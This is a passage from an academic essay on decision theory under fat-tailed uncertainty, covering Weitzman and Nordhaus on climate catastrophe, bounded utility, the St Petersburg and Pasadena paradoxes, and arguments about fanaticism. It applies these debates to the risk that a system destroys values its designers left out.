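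The two economists also disagree about the physical evidence. Weitzman drew on 22 studies of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. He averaged their upper ranges, allowed for carbon that warming itself might release, and assumed a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude." Nordhaus objected that averaging the studies' upper limits overstates the uncertainty. If one sample has ten observations and another has 10,000, the average of their limits is about 18 times as wide as the limit from the pooled data. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that the 22 studies are rival models rather than samples from a single one, and that even a 2 per cent chance would disturb him.

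Nordhaus then used a 400,000-year ice-core record to argue that warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide cannot exceed about 12°C, which would cut off the tail. Weitzman had already argued that a limit on temperature does not bound the harm, because nobody knows how much welfare people would lose if the world were 10°C hotter. Likewise, knowing the physical floor for an omitted value does not bound the loss unless one also knows how bad life at that floor would be.

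Nordhaus also objects that if the utility of zero consumption is minus infinity, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how improbable the collision. He finds this unrealistic and proposes treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Weitzman's capped model already meets the objection, since with λ at 1,000 and a probability of one in ten billion, people would pay only a ten-millionth of their consumption. Nordhaus and Weitzman hardly differ on this point, and philosophers have offered their own arguments for bounding utility.

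The remaining disagreement is about how much the tail matters when its contribution to expected loss is finite. Nordhaus describes planners deciding how far from a fault to allow buildings. They might first consider only earthquakes that happen once a century, then include those that happen once in a thousand years, then once in ten thousand. In most cases the right distance soon stops changing. In some it settles slowly, so rare earthquakes matter a lot, and under the dismal theorem it never settles. Nordhaus found no convincing evidence that climate change is a case of this last kind. But the argument about omitted values still holds if expected loss converges slowly to a large finite number.

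He also points out that the theorem contains no policies. An asteroid that nobody can deflect may dominate the expected loss without affecting any decision. This is a good objection to deriving a policy from an infinite expected loss. It is weaker against the argument about omitted values, because people can prevent the loss by not running the system.

Weitzman's main reply is that the difficulty remains even without the infinity. Economists can put a limit on utility or cut off the distribution, but the result is still a very large number whose size depends on details that nobody understands well. He also argues, without relying on an infinity, that if a policy maker gives equal probability to his fat-tailed model and a critic's thin-tailed one, policy should lean towards the fat-tailed model, because wrongly rejecting it would lead to a much larger loss. Similarly, if one adviser tells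 a homeowner that she needs full fire insurance and another, equally credible, says that she doesn't, she should lean towards buying it.

That is the argument from a modest credence, applied to rival climate models instead of rival accounts of value. It has the same weakness. The homeowner knows roughly what her house is worth, but the loss from ignoring the fat-tailed model depends on a cap that Weitzman says nobody knows.

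Both men agree that being able to reverse course matters. If carbon dioxide left the air quickly, people could wait to see how bad things were getting and then act. But Weitzman cites estimates that about 70 per cent of added carbon dioxide remains after 10 years, 35 after a century and 20 after a millennium. In the two-good example, switching the system off when y had fallen to 0.2 kept the essential loss to 3.4 points, so the loss depends heavily on whether people would notice in time and whether the switch would still work.

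### Safe savings and other utility functions

The infinite price in the dismal theorem is the price of the first unit of safe consumption, when people have set nothing aside. The economists Horowitz and Lange developed this point by asking what happens when people can invest safely. Once a person has put away any sure amount, her future consumption cannot fall below it, so her marginal utility has an upper limit, and so does its expectation.

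When the marginal value of saving is infinite at zero savings, it is best to save something, but not necessarily nearly everything. Suppose a person consumes 1 today and will consume 1 in the future, except for a 1 per cent chance that she will have nothing. Her utility in each period is −1/C, where C is her consumption, and she can store consumption safely, unit for unit. If she stores nothing, the marginal value of storage is infinite, but her best plan is to store only about 13 per cent of today's consumption. If the chance of having nothing is one in 10,000, she should store about 3 per cent.

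The objection depends on a store that survives the catastrophe, and it is hard to name one that would survive the worst cases of climate change. For an omitted value, the counterpart is a reserve that the machine cannot touch. If people could keep y from falling below 0.1 in the two-good example, the essential loss could not exceed 9 points.

Ikefuji and co-authors studied which utility functions suit which tails. Some functions keep expected marginal utility finite however fat the tail is. If utility is −e^(−C), for instance, where C is consumption, marginal utility never exceeds 1, so its expectation can't exceed 1 under any probability distribution. But this function also makes ruin mild. Falling from a consumption of 1 to 0 lowers utility by about 0.63, which is less than three times the loss from falling from 1 to ½. Choosing a utility function to suit the tail therefore also determines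 how bad a catastrophe can be.

Millner argued that social welfare may be unbounded even if each person's utility is bounded. Suppose every person's utility lies between 0 and 1, and society ranks outcomes by the sum of the logarithms of those utilities to give extra weight to the worst off. If one person's utility falls to zero, the sum is minus infinity. Whether the worst case is finite can thus depend on how a society combines people's interests as well as on what each person would give up to avoid it.

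### Uncertainty about substitutability itself

In his reply to Nordhaus, Weitzman also asked how easily extra consumption can make up for high temperatures. The standard climate models multiply consumption by a damage factor, which makes this fairly easy, because the elasticity of substitution between the two approaches 1. If damage is instead subtracted from utility, the elasticity is ½, and the models imply that emissions should be limited much more tightly, even without any uncertainty. Nobody has measured which form is right for extreme temperatures.

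Gollier treated the elasticity itself as uncertain for the services that nature provides. In his simplest example, this uncertainty raised the expected future price of such a service fivefold. His full model also makes economic growth uncertain, which has an opposing effect. A service that is hard to replace is worth most in rich futures, when an extra benefit matters least, so a careful investor discounts it more heavily.

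Gollier proves that the first effect is always larger. Let β be the inverse of the elasticity, so that a higher β means poorer substitution. For a known β, the value today of one unit of the service t years from now is proportional to e^(t(aβ + ½bβ²)), where a and b depend on how consumption and the service grow, and b is never negative. Plotted against β, this value curves upwards, so greater uncertainty about β with the same average raises the expected value.

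If beliefs about β follow a bell curve with variance v, the probability density at large β falls as e^(−β²/(2v)), while the value of a service delivered at time t rises as e^(½btβ²). When t exceeds 1/(bv), the value rises faster than the density falls, and the service is worth an infinite amount today. The dismal theorem rests on the same comparison, applied to consumption instead of substitutability. In the May 2017 version of the paper, where β drifts at random over time, Gollier put the cut-off at between 625 and 2,500 years.

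The December 2018 revision still gives an infinite value, but at a much earlier date. Gollier adds rare economic catastrophes, which have a 1.7 per cent chance of occurring each year and reduce consumption by 30 per cent on average. He assumes that β is constant but unknown, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The cut-off for infinite value is then 64 years. Compared with a unit of service today, a unit 40 years from now is worth about half as much, one in 45 years about 49 times as much, and one in 50 years more than 10^39 times as much. In the version published in a journal in March 2019, the elasticity still changes at random.

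Gollier's formula shows that almost all of the 50-year figure comes from one scenario, in which a catastrophe happens in every one of the 50 years and β is around −23. In the model, 50 catastrophes in a row have a probability of about 10^−88. A negative β makes no economic sense here, because it means a negative elasticity of substitution, but a bell curve centred on 1 still gives it some probability. Ruling out negative values would remove the 50-year figure but not the infinity beyond 64 years, because large positive values of β also produce an infinity.

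The infinite value is thus a poor guide to what nature is worth, but the proof that uncertainty about substitutability raises value does not depend on it. If beliefs limit β to some range, the value is finite at every horizon. Gollier shows that even then, the discount rate for the very distant future approaches the rate for one end of the range, whatever the average belief is.

*Beneath the trees* (2025) uses a macroeconomic model that includes natural capital, in which the estimated cost of emitting carbon is highly sensitive to the elasticity of substitution in production. The uncertainty in the model, however, is about productivity rather than the elasticity. Adding this uncertainty raises the estimated cost by between 0.13 and 39 per cent, depending on whether people form consumption habits.

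The elasticity may also change with conditions. In *Limits to Substitution between Ecosystem Services and Manufactured Goods*, Drupp assumes that people need some minimum amount of nature's services to subsist, and he finds an average elasticity that starts at about 2 and declines over time. If he is right, measuring how easily people trade two goods while both are plentiful may reveal little about how easily they would trade them when one is near the minimum.

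### Where the analogy holds

The three arguments differ in what is uncertain. Weitzman assumes the utility function is known, up to the cap, and is unsure how far consumption will fall. Gollier is unsure how well other goods can replace a service. In the argument about omitted values, people know roughly what state the machine will put the world in but are unsure what they value. The formulas are alike because in each case the loss from an unlikely possibility grows much faster than its probability shrinks.

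The differences affect how far the economists' results carry over. Weitzman uses a single utility function, so a point of utility means the same thing in every future, and Gollier measures all value in consumption. Someone who is unsure whether a value is essential has two utility functions, and the economists' work gives no rule for comparing them.

Evidence about omitted values is also harder to get. Climate scientists can narrow the range of possible warming, at least slowly, and Gollier expects people to learn β over time by watching how the price of a service moves with consumption. But as long as an omitted value is plentiful, people's choices provide only indirect evidence about how they would value the last 1 per cent of it.

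One result from the economics does carry over, and it is a problem for the argument from a modest credence. In the two-good example, suppose y falls to 0.01, and ignore the small gain from extra x. The loss is 99 points if the elasticity is ½, about 5,000 points if it is ⅓ and about 25 million points if it is ⅕. A person with credences of 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and one in a million in these three elasticities gets about 1 point of expected loss from the first, 5 from the second and 25 from the third. She has no obvious reason to stop at ½, and each lower elasticity she considers adds more to her expected loss than the one before.

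Whether the total is finite depends on how quickly her credence falls as the accounts become steeper. If it falls by a constant factor each time β rises by 1, the total is finite only if that factor is greater than 100 when the floor is 0.01, or greater than 10,000 when the floor is 0.0001. A bell curve over β would make the total finite at any floor, because it falls faster than any constant factor. But ordinary people's expected loss depends on their credences in elasticities of ⅕, and those credences are not precise enough to test.

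## The view that the worst case is finite

A person who gives some credence to ever steeper accounts of an omitted value can end up with an infinite expected loss, even though each account alone gives a finite one. Some philosophers and economists think the fault lies in the utility scale, which should be bounded so that no outcome can be worse than some fixed amount. A bound would limit how much a small credence that the omitted value is essential can add to the expected loss, but how much this helps depends on where the bound is set.

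### Games with no fair price

The oldest argument for a bound comes from a puzzle that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the modern version, in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if the first heads comes on the first flip, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings (½ × 2, ¼ × 4 and so on), and there are infinitely many possible results, so the expected winnings are infinite. A person who maximizes expected money should therefore pay everything she owns to play once, although she has a three in four chance of winning no more than $4.

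The mathematician Cramér replied in 1728 that a sensible person gets no more use out of twenty million coins than out of ten million. If utility has such a ceiling, the expectation is finite. He also saw that the expectation can be finite without a ceiling if each extra coin matters less than the one before. But in 1934 Menger pointed out that larger prizes bring the puzzle back. If the prize after n flips is worth 2ⁿ units of utility to the player, it makes no difference that she values each extra coin less.

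The expected loss can be infinite even if every account of an omitted value implies a finite loss. This happens if there is an endless series of accounts, each half as credible as the last but with twice the loss, because each then adds the same amount to the expected loss.

In the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Nover and Hájek devised in 2004, the expectation is undefined. If a coin first lands heads on flip n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and pays 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is even. The possible results contribute 1, −½, ⅓, −¼ and so on to the expectation. Added in that order, these come to about 0.69, but other orders can give any total, and nothing about the game favours one order. Sprenger and Heesen point out in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations* that the Altadena game pays a dollar more than the Pasadena game whatever happens, yet expected utility theory does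 not imply that it is better. If utility is bounded, each game has a single finite expectation, and Altadena's is higher.

An expected loss would be undefined in this way for someone who gave credence both to accounts on which a machine does ever greater harm and to accounts on which it does ever greater good. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that people already face such prospects. An option with any chance, however small, of leading to a Pasadena game has no expected value, so a person who can't rule such games out can't compare any of her options. Wilkinson sees a weakness in this argument, since refusing to rule out any outcome is more reasonable than refusing to rule out any probability distribution over outcomes. He puts more weight on a model in which the value of humanity's distant future itself has a distribution with an undefined expected value.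 He considers risk aversion as a way out, but prefers to extend expected value theory so that it can compare these prospects without putting a bound on value.

### Clashes with the axioms of choice

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) shows that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as though she had probabilities and utilities and maximized expected utility. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, recounts that Fishburn and Savage later discovered that these axioms also require utility to be bounded, which Savage had not foreseen.

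One axiom behind that argument, completeness, is less compelling than the others because it requires a person to rank every conceivable act against every other, including acts that work like the St Petersburg game. Wakker thinks this axiom is at fault. He relaxes it, keeps the rest, and proves a version of Savage's theorem in which utility can be unbounded as long as the acts under comparison have finite expected utility. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, had already given axioms for a set of gambles that all have finite expectations, and these axioms don't require utility to be bounded. Savage's framework therefore supports a bound only for people who think rationality requires ranking every gamble one can describe.

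In *Infinite Prospects* (2020), the philosophers Jeffrey Sanford Russell (not the computer scientist Stuart Russell) and Yoaav Isaacs argue instead from the bad choices that unbounded utility leads to. They imagine Lin, who values money without limit and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger offers her a ticket for another such game, plus $100, in exchange for hers. The trip to make the trade costs only $50, so she sets out. On the doorstep she learns that the stranger's game has ended and his ticket is worth $16. Her own game is still undecided, so her ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. She keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had turned out to be worth, so she could have known in advance that staying at home was certain to be better.

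Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. According to this principle, if option B is at least as good as option A given each answer on a list of possible answers to a question, then B is at least as good as A before anyone learns the answer, even if the list is infinite. Most decision theorists already accept this when the list is finite, because people who violate it choose plans that are sure to do worse than others they could have chosen, and sometimes pay to avoid information. Russell and Isaacs see no reason why these arguments would fail when the list is infinite. They assume completeness, meaning that any two options can be compared, so Lin could avoid this objection by refusing to compare the tickets. But then she would have no opinion on whether $100 plus a ticket with the same odds as hers is better than hers alone, which is hard to defend.

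A person whose expected loss over accounts of value is infinite is in a position like Lin's. Her loss would be finite whichever account she discovered to be true, so she should welcome learning that any particular account is true, however terrible, because that would be better than her present uncertainty.

The online essay *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* contains a short proof of a similar conflict that does not assume completeness. It concerns gains, but it works equally well for losses:

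1. Suppose there is an endless series of losses, each more than twice as bad as the last. A half chance of the next loss, with no loss otherwise, is then worse than the present loss for certain.
2. Let G be a gamble that gives the first loss with probability ½, the next with probability ¼, the next with probability ⅛, and so on.
3. Replace each loss in G with a half chance of the next one. Every part of the gamble has become worse, so the new gamble should be worse than G.
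4. But the new gamble gives no loss with probability ½, the second loss with probability ¼, the third with probability ⅛, and so on. It is G with its first loss removed, so it should be better than G.

The essay lists several ways out, including ignoring small probabilities and allowing utility to be unbounded in one direction only. The essential account in the two-good example is already unbounded in only one direction, since a good's utility never rises above 1 but falls without limit. The upper bound does not help here, because the proof above uses only losses.

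A more promising reply appears in a comment under *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*. The commenter says that nearly all the trouble comes from combining unbounded utility with probabilities that give no finite expectation. Unbounded utility is harmless if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. The two-good example easily meets that condition, because it has only two accounts and a floor above zero. The paradoxes threaten the argument only when a person spreads her credence over infinitely many accounts, each steeper than the last.

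### What small risks of death show

The Countable Sure Thing Principle does not rule out infinite losses. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who would rather go to the aquarium than to the park, and to the park than stay at home. She prefers even the slightest increase in her chance of the aquarium to any increase in her chance of the park. Her preferences satisfy the principle, but no assignment of real numbers as utilities can represent them. Someone could regard an omitted value the same way, and then any risk of losing it would outweigh everything else.

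People's willingness to run small risks of death, which underlies the value-of-life cap, is evidence against such attitudes. People who cross streets and board aeroplanes may instead be ignoring tiny probabilities, a policy that Sprenger and Heesen show gives arbitrary results. In the Pasadena game, ignoring the rarest losses gives a value of plus infinity, and ignoring the rarest gains gives minus infinity.

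People's willingness to risk death shows that it is finitely bad, but not that there is a limit to how bad things can get. Every prize in the St Petersburg game is finite, yet the prizes have no upper limit. The view therefore needs both arguments. Risk-taking counts against infinitely bad outcomes, and the Countable Sure Thing Principle rules out an endless series of finite ones, each twice as bad as the last. If both arguments hold for every outcome, utility must be bounded. However, a person's behaviour in traffic tells us little about how she would weigh the loss of something that all of humanity values.

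### How low the limit must be

Suppose there is a limit on the loss. In the two-good example with the floor at 0.01, the loss is 0.35 if the goods are substitutable and 98.3 if they are essential, so a limit of 1,000 or 100 would change nothing. With a 1 per cent credence in essentiality, the essential case supplies 74 per cent of the expected loss. A limit of 50 would reduce that share to 59 per cent, a limit of about 34 would reduce it to half, and a limit of about 10 would reduce it to 22 per cent.

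The substitutable loss never exceeds 0.54 points, however low the floor is. So with any limit on the loss above about 53 points, a 1 per cent credence that the omitted values are essential can still supply most of the expected loss.

A loose limit affects the size of the expected loss much more than whether essentiality dominates it. With the floor at 0.0001 and 1 per cent credence, the expected loss is about 100 points without a limit and about 1.5 points with a limit of 100. Essentiality still accounts for two-thirds of the loss, but a person would give up far less to avoid it. The limit needed to support a view on whether the possibility of an essential value dominates may therefore differ from the limit needed to support a view on how much to spend on preventing its loss.

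If the limit is a simple cut-off, it also makes very different states equally bad. On the essential account, the loss reaches 34 points when y has fallen to about 0.028. With a cut-off there, a world that kept 2.8 per cent of y would be no better than one that kept 0.01 per cent, which nobody who thought y essential would accept. A gentler limit avoids this by compressing the scale near the bottom without making different states equal.

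### Ranking outcomes and weighing risks

The scale can be compressed because the large loss in the example depends on two separate claims. The first is that nothing can make up for losing y. This claim is about how a person ranks sure outcomes, and one could test it by offering her trades that involve no uncertainty. The second is that losing y is 98 times as bad as losing one point. This claim is about risk, because numbers on a utility scale represent how a person weighs a chance of one outcome against a chance of another.

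Two formulas from the earlier table on elasticity rank the sure outcomes in the same order and can replace those in the example:

- If y is essential, use 2 / (1/x + 1/y) instead of the sum of 1 − 1/x and 1 − 1/y.
- If the goods are substitutable, use ((√x + √y) / 2)² instead of the sum of 2(√x − 1) and 2(√y − 1).

Both new formulas give the starting world a score of 1 and each good a marginal utility of ½ there, so the two accounts are matched as before.

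When y reaches 0.01, the loss is 0.98 if y is essential and 0.17 if the goods are substitutable. A 1 per cent credence in essentiality now contributes under 6 per cent of the expected loss, compared with 74 per cent under the old formulas, and the break-even credence rises from 0.35 to 14.5 per cent. Under the old formulas, lowering the floor to 0.0001 reduced the break-even credence. Now it raises the break-even credence to about 19 per cent, because the loss in the essential case can hardly grow further, while the loss in the substitutable case still can.

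The change also affects whether to run the system. When it could exchange each unit of y for eight units of x, the earlier formulas implied that anyone with more than about 2.2 per cent credence that y is essential should refuse to run it. Under the new formulas, she should refuse only if her credence exceeds about 59 per cent. Two people could agree about every trade between sure outcomes, both have 10 per cent credence that y is essential, and still disagree about whether to run the system because they use different formulas.

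The new formulas give the amount c such that having c of each good would be just as good as the actual state. If y is essential, having 2.98 of x and 0.01 of y is as good as having about 0.02 of each. If the goods are substitutable, it is as good as having about 0.83 of each. These equivalents depend only on how a person ranks sure outcomes. She must then decide how much a chance of living with c of each good matters to her. The table shows four possible answers, all with the same slope at the starting point.

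| Utility of having c of each good | Bounded below? | Loss if substitutable | Loss if essential | Share due to a 1% credence in essentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | yes | 0.17 | 0.98 | 6% |
| log c | no | 0.18 | 3.9 | 18% |
| −1.02 / (c + 0.01) | yes | 0.20 | 33 | 63% |
| −1/c | no | 0.20 | 49 | 71% |

The result depends on how steeply utility falls between the starting state and the state that the machine brings about. Whether utility has a lower bound is a poor guide to it. The 1 per cent credence accounts for less than a fifth of the expected loss with logarithmic utility, where losses have no limit, but for most of it with the utility function in the third row, where no loss can exceed 101 points.

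The original example hid this choice. When a person adds up the utilities of separate goods using formulas of that kind, a single number controls both how poorly the goods substitute for each other and how strongly she avoids risk. The essential account therefore included a much stronger aversion to risk, which caused most of its 98-point loss.

Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, makes the same distinction when discussing very long odds. One can hold that value itself is bounded, or that value is unbounded but the utility function people should use for risky choices is bounded. A participant in the online discussion *Utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* suggests the second option to utilitarians, who could add up everyone's welfare as usual and then maximize the expected value of a bounded, increasing function of the total, such as the arctangent. Russell warns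 that separating the two ideas requires a scale of value that does not come from attitudes to risk, and that not every theory provides one.

### Total losses and separate limits

Some values may be essential in a stronger way, because without them nothing else is worth having. Suppose the value of a world is the value of everything else in it multiplied by a factor for conscious experience, which is zero when nobody experiences anything. A world full of music and gardens would then be worthless if no one were there to hear or see them, and more music would not help. The loss would be total but finite, since it equals what the world was worth before.

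A small credence in such a total loss contributes most of the expected loss only if the loss on the substitutable account is very small. If the starting world is worth 100 points and the substitutable account gives a loss of 10, the two accounts contribute equally when the credence in total loss is about 9 per cent. For a 1 per cent credence to contribute half the expected loss, the loss on the substitutable account would have to be about one point. A worthless world may also not be the worst case, since a world of widespread misery would be worse than an empty one. Anyone who argues that the world's value cannot fall below zero must therefore explain why the machine could not bring about such misery.

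Russell gives another bounded case in which nothing can fully make up for the loss. He imagines that the universe's total value is the value of what happens nearby plus the value of what happens in a distant galaxy, each with an upper limit. Suppose each limit is 1 and the distant galaxy is already worth 0.95. If nearby value falls from 0.8 to 0.1, improving the distant galaxy can make up for at most 0.05 of the lost 0.7. Nearby value is therefore essential by the earlier definition, even though no loss can exceed a modest fixed amount.

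Limiting the utility of each good separately, to stop essential values from dominating, can also make more values essential. In the two-good example, if the goods are substitutable, a gain of 2 points from x makes up for losing all of y. If the utility of x could never rise by more than 1.5 points, no amount of x could make up for losing y, so y would be essential. A single limit on total utility, as with the arctangent, avoids this because it doesn't change the ranking of sure outcomes.

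### Choosing the limit

Russell and Isaacs find most arguments for bounded utility unimpressive. They doubt that people's utilities are bounded, and they think that even if they were, this would not settle what rationality permits. They also don't trust intuitions about long odds, because people reason badly about large numbers. In one experiment, people offered about the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000.

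Russell and Isaacs also take seriously some counterexamples to their own principle. Vann McGee objected that if utility is bounded, a person should give up a thousand years of bliss for a chocolate bar today, as long as the bliss would start late enough. This assumes that the chocolate bar always adds the same amount of utility. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne avoid that assumption with Methuselah, who says he would prefer any nonzero chance of extra life to a guaranteed dollar, if the extra life were long enough. His preferences seem reasonable, but no bounded utility function fits them. Russell and Isaacs say that they don't know what to make of such cases, and that versions about saving large numbers of people from harm trouble them most.

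The versions of this view that matter for omitted values are those that limit how bad an outcome can be. If badness has a limit, then once enough people are suffering, doubling their number adds almost nothing to the loss. Anyone who thinks each sufferer matters equally may find that hard to accept. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, lists further problems with refusing to let small chances of enormous outcomes determine a choice, including that choices can then depend on distant events nobody can affect.

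Even if there is a limit, nothing so far fixes its size. Sprenger and Heesen concede that in their framework each person has her own bounded scale, and so her own price for a gamble. They qualify this by proving that people with different bounded scales come to agree on the price of the average payoff from many independent plays of the Pasadena game. This result helps little with omitted values, because a machine can destroy a value only once, so there is no long run over which to average the losses.

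A better defence of a particular limit would start from choices about risk. Suppose a person knows that y is essential and is offered a gamble. If she wins, she gets 10 per cent more of both goods. If she loses, y falls to 0.01. Under the bounded formula 2 / (1/x + 1/y), she should accept if the chance of losing is below about 9 per cent. Under the original essential account, she should accept only if it is below about 0.18 per cent. If she would refuse even when the chance of losing was half a per cent, her scale is steep enough for a 1 per cent credence in essentiality to supply roughly half or more of her expected loss, whether or not the scale has a lower limit.

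## The objection that the argument is fanatical

Suppose a person thinks utility falls so steeply as an omitted value disappears that a 1 per cent credence that the value is essential accounts for most of her expected loss. Critics can accept her scale and still reject the argument as *fanatical*, meaning that it lets a tiny probability of a vast enough outcome outweigh any sure, moderate one. If the argument is sound at 1 per cent, it is hard to see why it would fail at one in a billion if the possible loss is large enough.

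### From 1 per cent to one in a billion

Russell starts with a sacrifice that few people would call fanatical. Kayla's cough is almost certainly an allergy, but she misses her mother's birthday because her grandfather will be there and there is a small chance that she has COVID-19. He contrasts this with an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which implies that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one part in a million million million million is better than saving a hundred thousand lives.

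In the two-good example, lowering the floor is enough to turn the first kind of case into the second. The table extends the earlier break-even figures to much lower floors and also gives the share of the expected loss that comes from a one-in-a-billion credence that y is essential.

| Floor of y | Loss if essential | Break-even credence | Share due to a one-in-a-billion credence |
|---|---|---|---|
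| 0.01 | 98.3 | 1 in 280 | almost none |
| 0.0001 | 9,998 | 1 in 19,000 | 0.002% |
| one millionth | about a million | 1 in 1.9 million | 0.2% |
| one billionth | about a billion | 1 in 1.9 billion | 65% |
| one trillionth | about a trillion | 1 in 1.9 trillion | over 99.9% |

The odds change smoothly from cases like Kayla's to cases like Bostrom's, and no row marks where caution becomes fanaticism. At the lowest floor, the advice is very strange. Suppose a person has a credence of one in a billion that y is essential, and her only alternative to running the system is a world with 1 per cent of x and 1 per cent of y. She is almost certain that the goods are substitutable, and if they are, running the system leaves a world as good as one with three-quarters of each. Yet her expected loss is about 1,000 points if she runs the system and 3.6 points if she doesn't, so to minimise expected loss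 she should choose the world with 1 per cent of each.

Accounts on which losses rise more steeply lead to the same result without lowering the floor. Even with the floor at 0.01, a one-in-a-billion credence that the elasticity is ⅐ adds about 167 points to the expected loss.

The objection is that the argument's fifth premise, which weighs each loss by the credence in it, leads to what Russell calls Negative Fanaticism once floors can be arbitrarily low or accounts arbitrarily steep. Negative Fanaticism is the principle that, for any sure loss and any probability above zero, there is some finite loss so large that the sure loss is better than that probability of the larger one. One can accept the argument for a particular omitted value with a particular floor without accepting this principle. With a floor of 0.01 and an elasticity of ½, for example, a one-in-a-billion credence adds almost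 nothing to the expected loss.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

It is hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something else that seems just as wrong. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap makes the prize ten times larger and the probability only a tenth of a per cent smaller, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than one in 10^21.

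Any theory of how to value gambles must do one of three things with such a sequence:

- A *reckless* theory accepts every swap, so for any sure good there is some vast prize worth pursuing instead, at any odds. This is fanaticism about gains.
- A *timid* theory refuses at some point. It lets a slight fall in probability outweigh any increase in the prize, however large.
- A *non-transitive* theory accepts each swap but denies that the last ticket is better than the first, even though each is better than the one before.

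Beckstead and Thomas largely set the last option aside and point out that the same trilemma arises for losses. Applied to omitted values, it is a problem for anyone who accepts the argument at 1 per cent and rejects it at one in a billion. A sequence of prospects can start with a 1 per cent credence in some large loss, with each step multiplying the loss by ten and the credence by 0.999. Each step seems to make the prospect worse, and after about 16,100 steps the credence is below one in a billion. To reject the argument at that credence, they have to say that at some step no increase in the loss, however large, would make up for the slightly lower credence.

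Putting a limit on how bad an outcome can be is timidity about losses, which Beckstead and Thomas find even less plausible than timidity about gains because it makes people seek risks. Suppose ten billion years of misery is already close to that limit. Option A gives a person ten billion years of misery if a coin lands heads and an hour of happiness if it lands tails. Option B gives her 10^80 years of misery on heads and an hour and one second of happiness on tails. B comes out better because the extra misery hardly counts. Many people would find that harder to accept than a limit on how good a life can be, since extra years of misery don't seem to matter less and less.

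Recklessness has its own problems. If any finite loss is worth accepting to avoid a small enough chance of a larger one, then it is also worth accepting to avoid any chance of an infinite loss. Beckstead and Thomas describe a society that is almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and that can either build a utopia or look for ways to achieve infinite value. If the society were reckless, it would probably devote nearly all its resources to the search. They say that recklessness about losses leads to similar problems. In the two-good example, if the floor of y is exactly zero, the loss on the essential account is infinite. Anyone with any credence in both that floor and that account therefore has an infinite expected loss, whatever else she believes.

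### The argument from ancient Egypt

Wilkinson thinks people should accept fanaticism because rejecting it is worse. One of his arguments is about scale. If one gamble is better than another, it should presumably still be better after every value in both is multiplied by ten. A limit on losses violates this. Suppose that losses count in full up to 1,000 points and that anything worse counts as 1,000. A sure loss of 40 is then better than a 10 per cent chance of losing 500, which has an expected loss of 50. Multiply everything by ten, and the sure loss is 400, while the gamble counts as a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of only 100, so the gamble is now better. Wilkinson shows that a theory can reject fanaticism and still pass this test only if it is absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in probability. His argument concerns gains, but it applies equally to losses.

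His other main argument adapts an old objection to the view that a population's value is its average well-being. On that view, whether to have a child today depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems absurd. Beckstead and Thomas built a similar argument against timidity and say it has an analogue for losses, which the table illustrates with an example in lives lost.

| | Probability 10% | Probability 0.01% | Otherwise |
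|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Option Y | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Losses in a distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| X plus the distant losses | 1,001,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Y plus the distant losses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Y is clearly better than X, since it has a far lower chance of losing far fewer lives. The distant losses are the same under either option, so Y should still be better when they are included. It follows that a 10.01 per cent chance of losing 1,000 lives is better than a 10 per cent chance of losing about a million. Anyone who reasons this way in every such case can never be timid about losses and so, by the trilemma, must be fanatical about them.

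The weak point is *separability*, the principle that unaffected events never matter. Building on a result by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, Goodsell and Russell showed that separability conflicts with *stochastic dominance*, a principle almost nobody wants to give up. Under stochastic dominance, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some.

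An example with losses shows the conflict. Suppose a disaster would kill 2 people with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, and so on, as in the St Petersburg game. Option H causes it if a separate coin lands heads, and option T causes it if the coin lands tails, so the two are equally bad. Now suppose the same disaster will also strike a distant galaxy if the coin lands heads, whichever option is chosen. With H, the deaths double on heads and nobody dies on tails, so there is a ½ chance of no deaths, ¼ of 4, ⅛ of 8, and so on. With T, exactly one disaster happens either way, so there is a ½ chance of 2 deaths, ¼ of 4, ⅛ of 8, and so on. H is now clearly better, although the distant events are the same under both options.

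Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, replies that people should apply separability only when the distant events are statistically independent of the choice. The distant disaster above depends on the same coin as H and T, so the contradiction disappears. This restriction also blocks the argument in the table, because its distant losses are tied to the options too. Wilkinson replaces that argument with one that relies on wide uncertainty about distant events.

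Suppose a person must choose between a sure loss of 1 point and a 1 per cent chance of losing 150. She is also unsure how much good exists elsewhere in the universe. The amount follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 points, so larger amounts are steadily less likely. When she adds this amount to each option, the sure loss is at least as likely as the gamble to reach every possible total, and more likely to reach many of them. The sure loss is therefore better by stochastic dominance, and the restricted principle implies that it is also better when she leaves the distant goods out.

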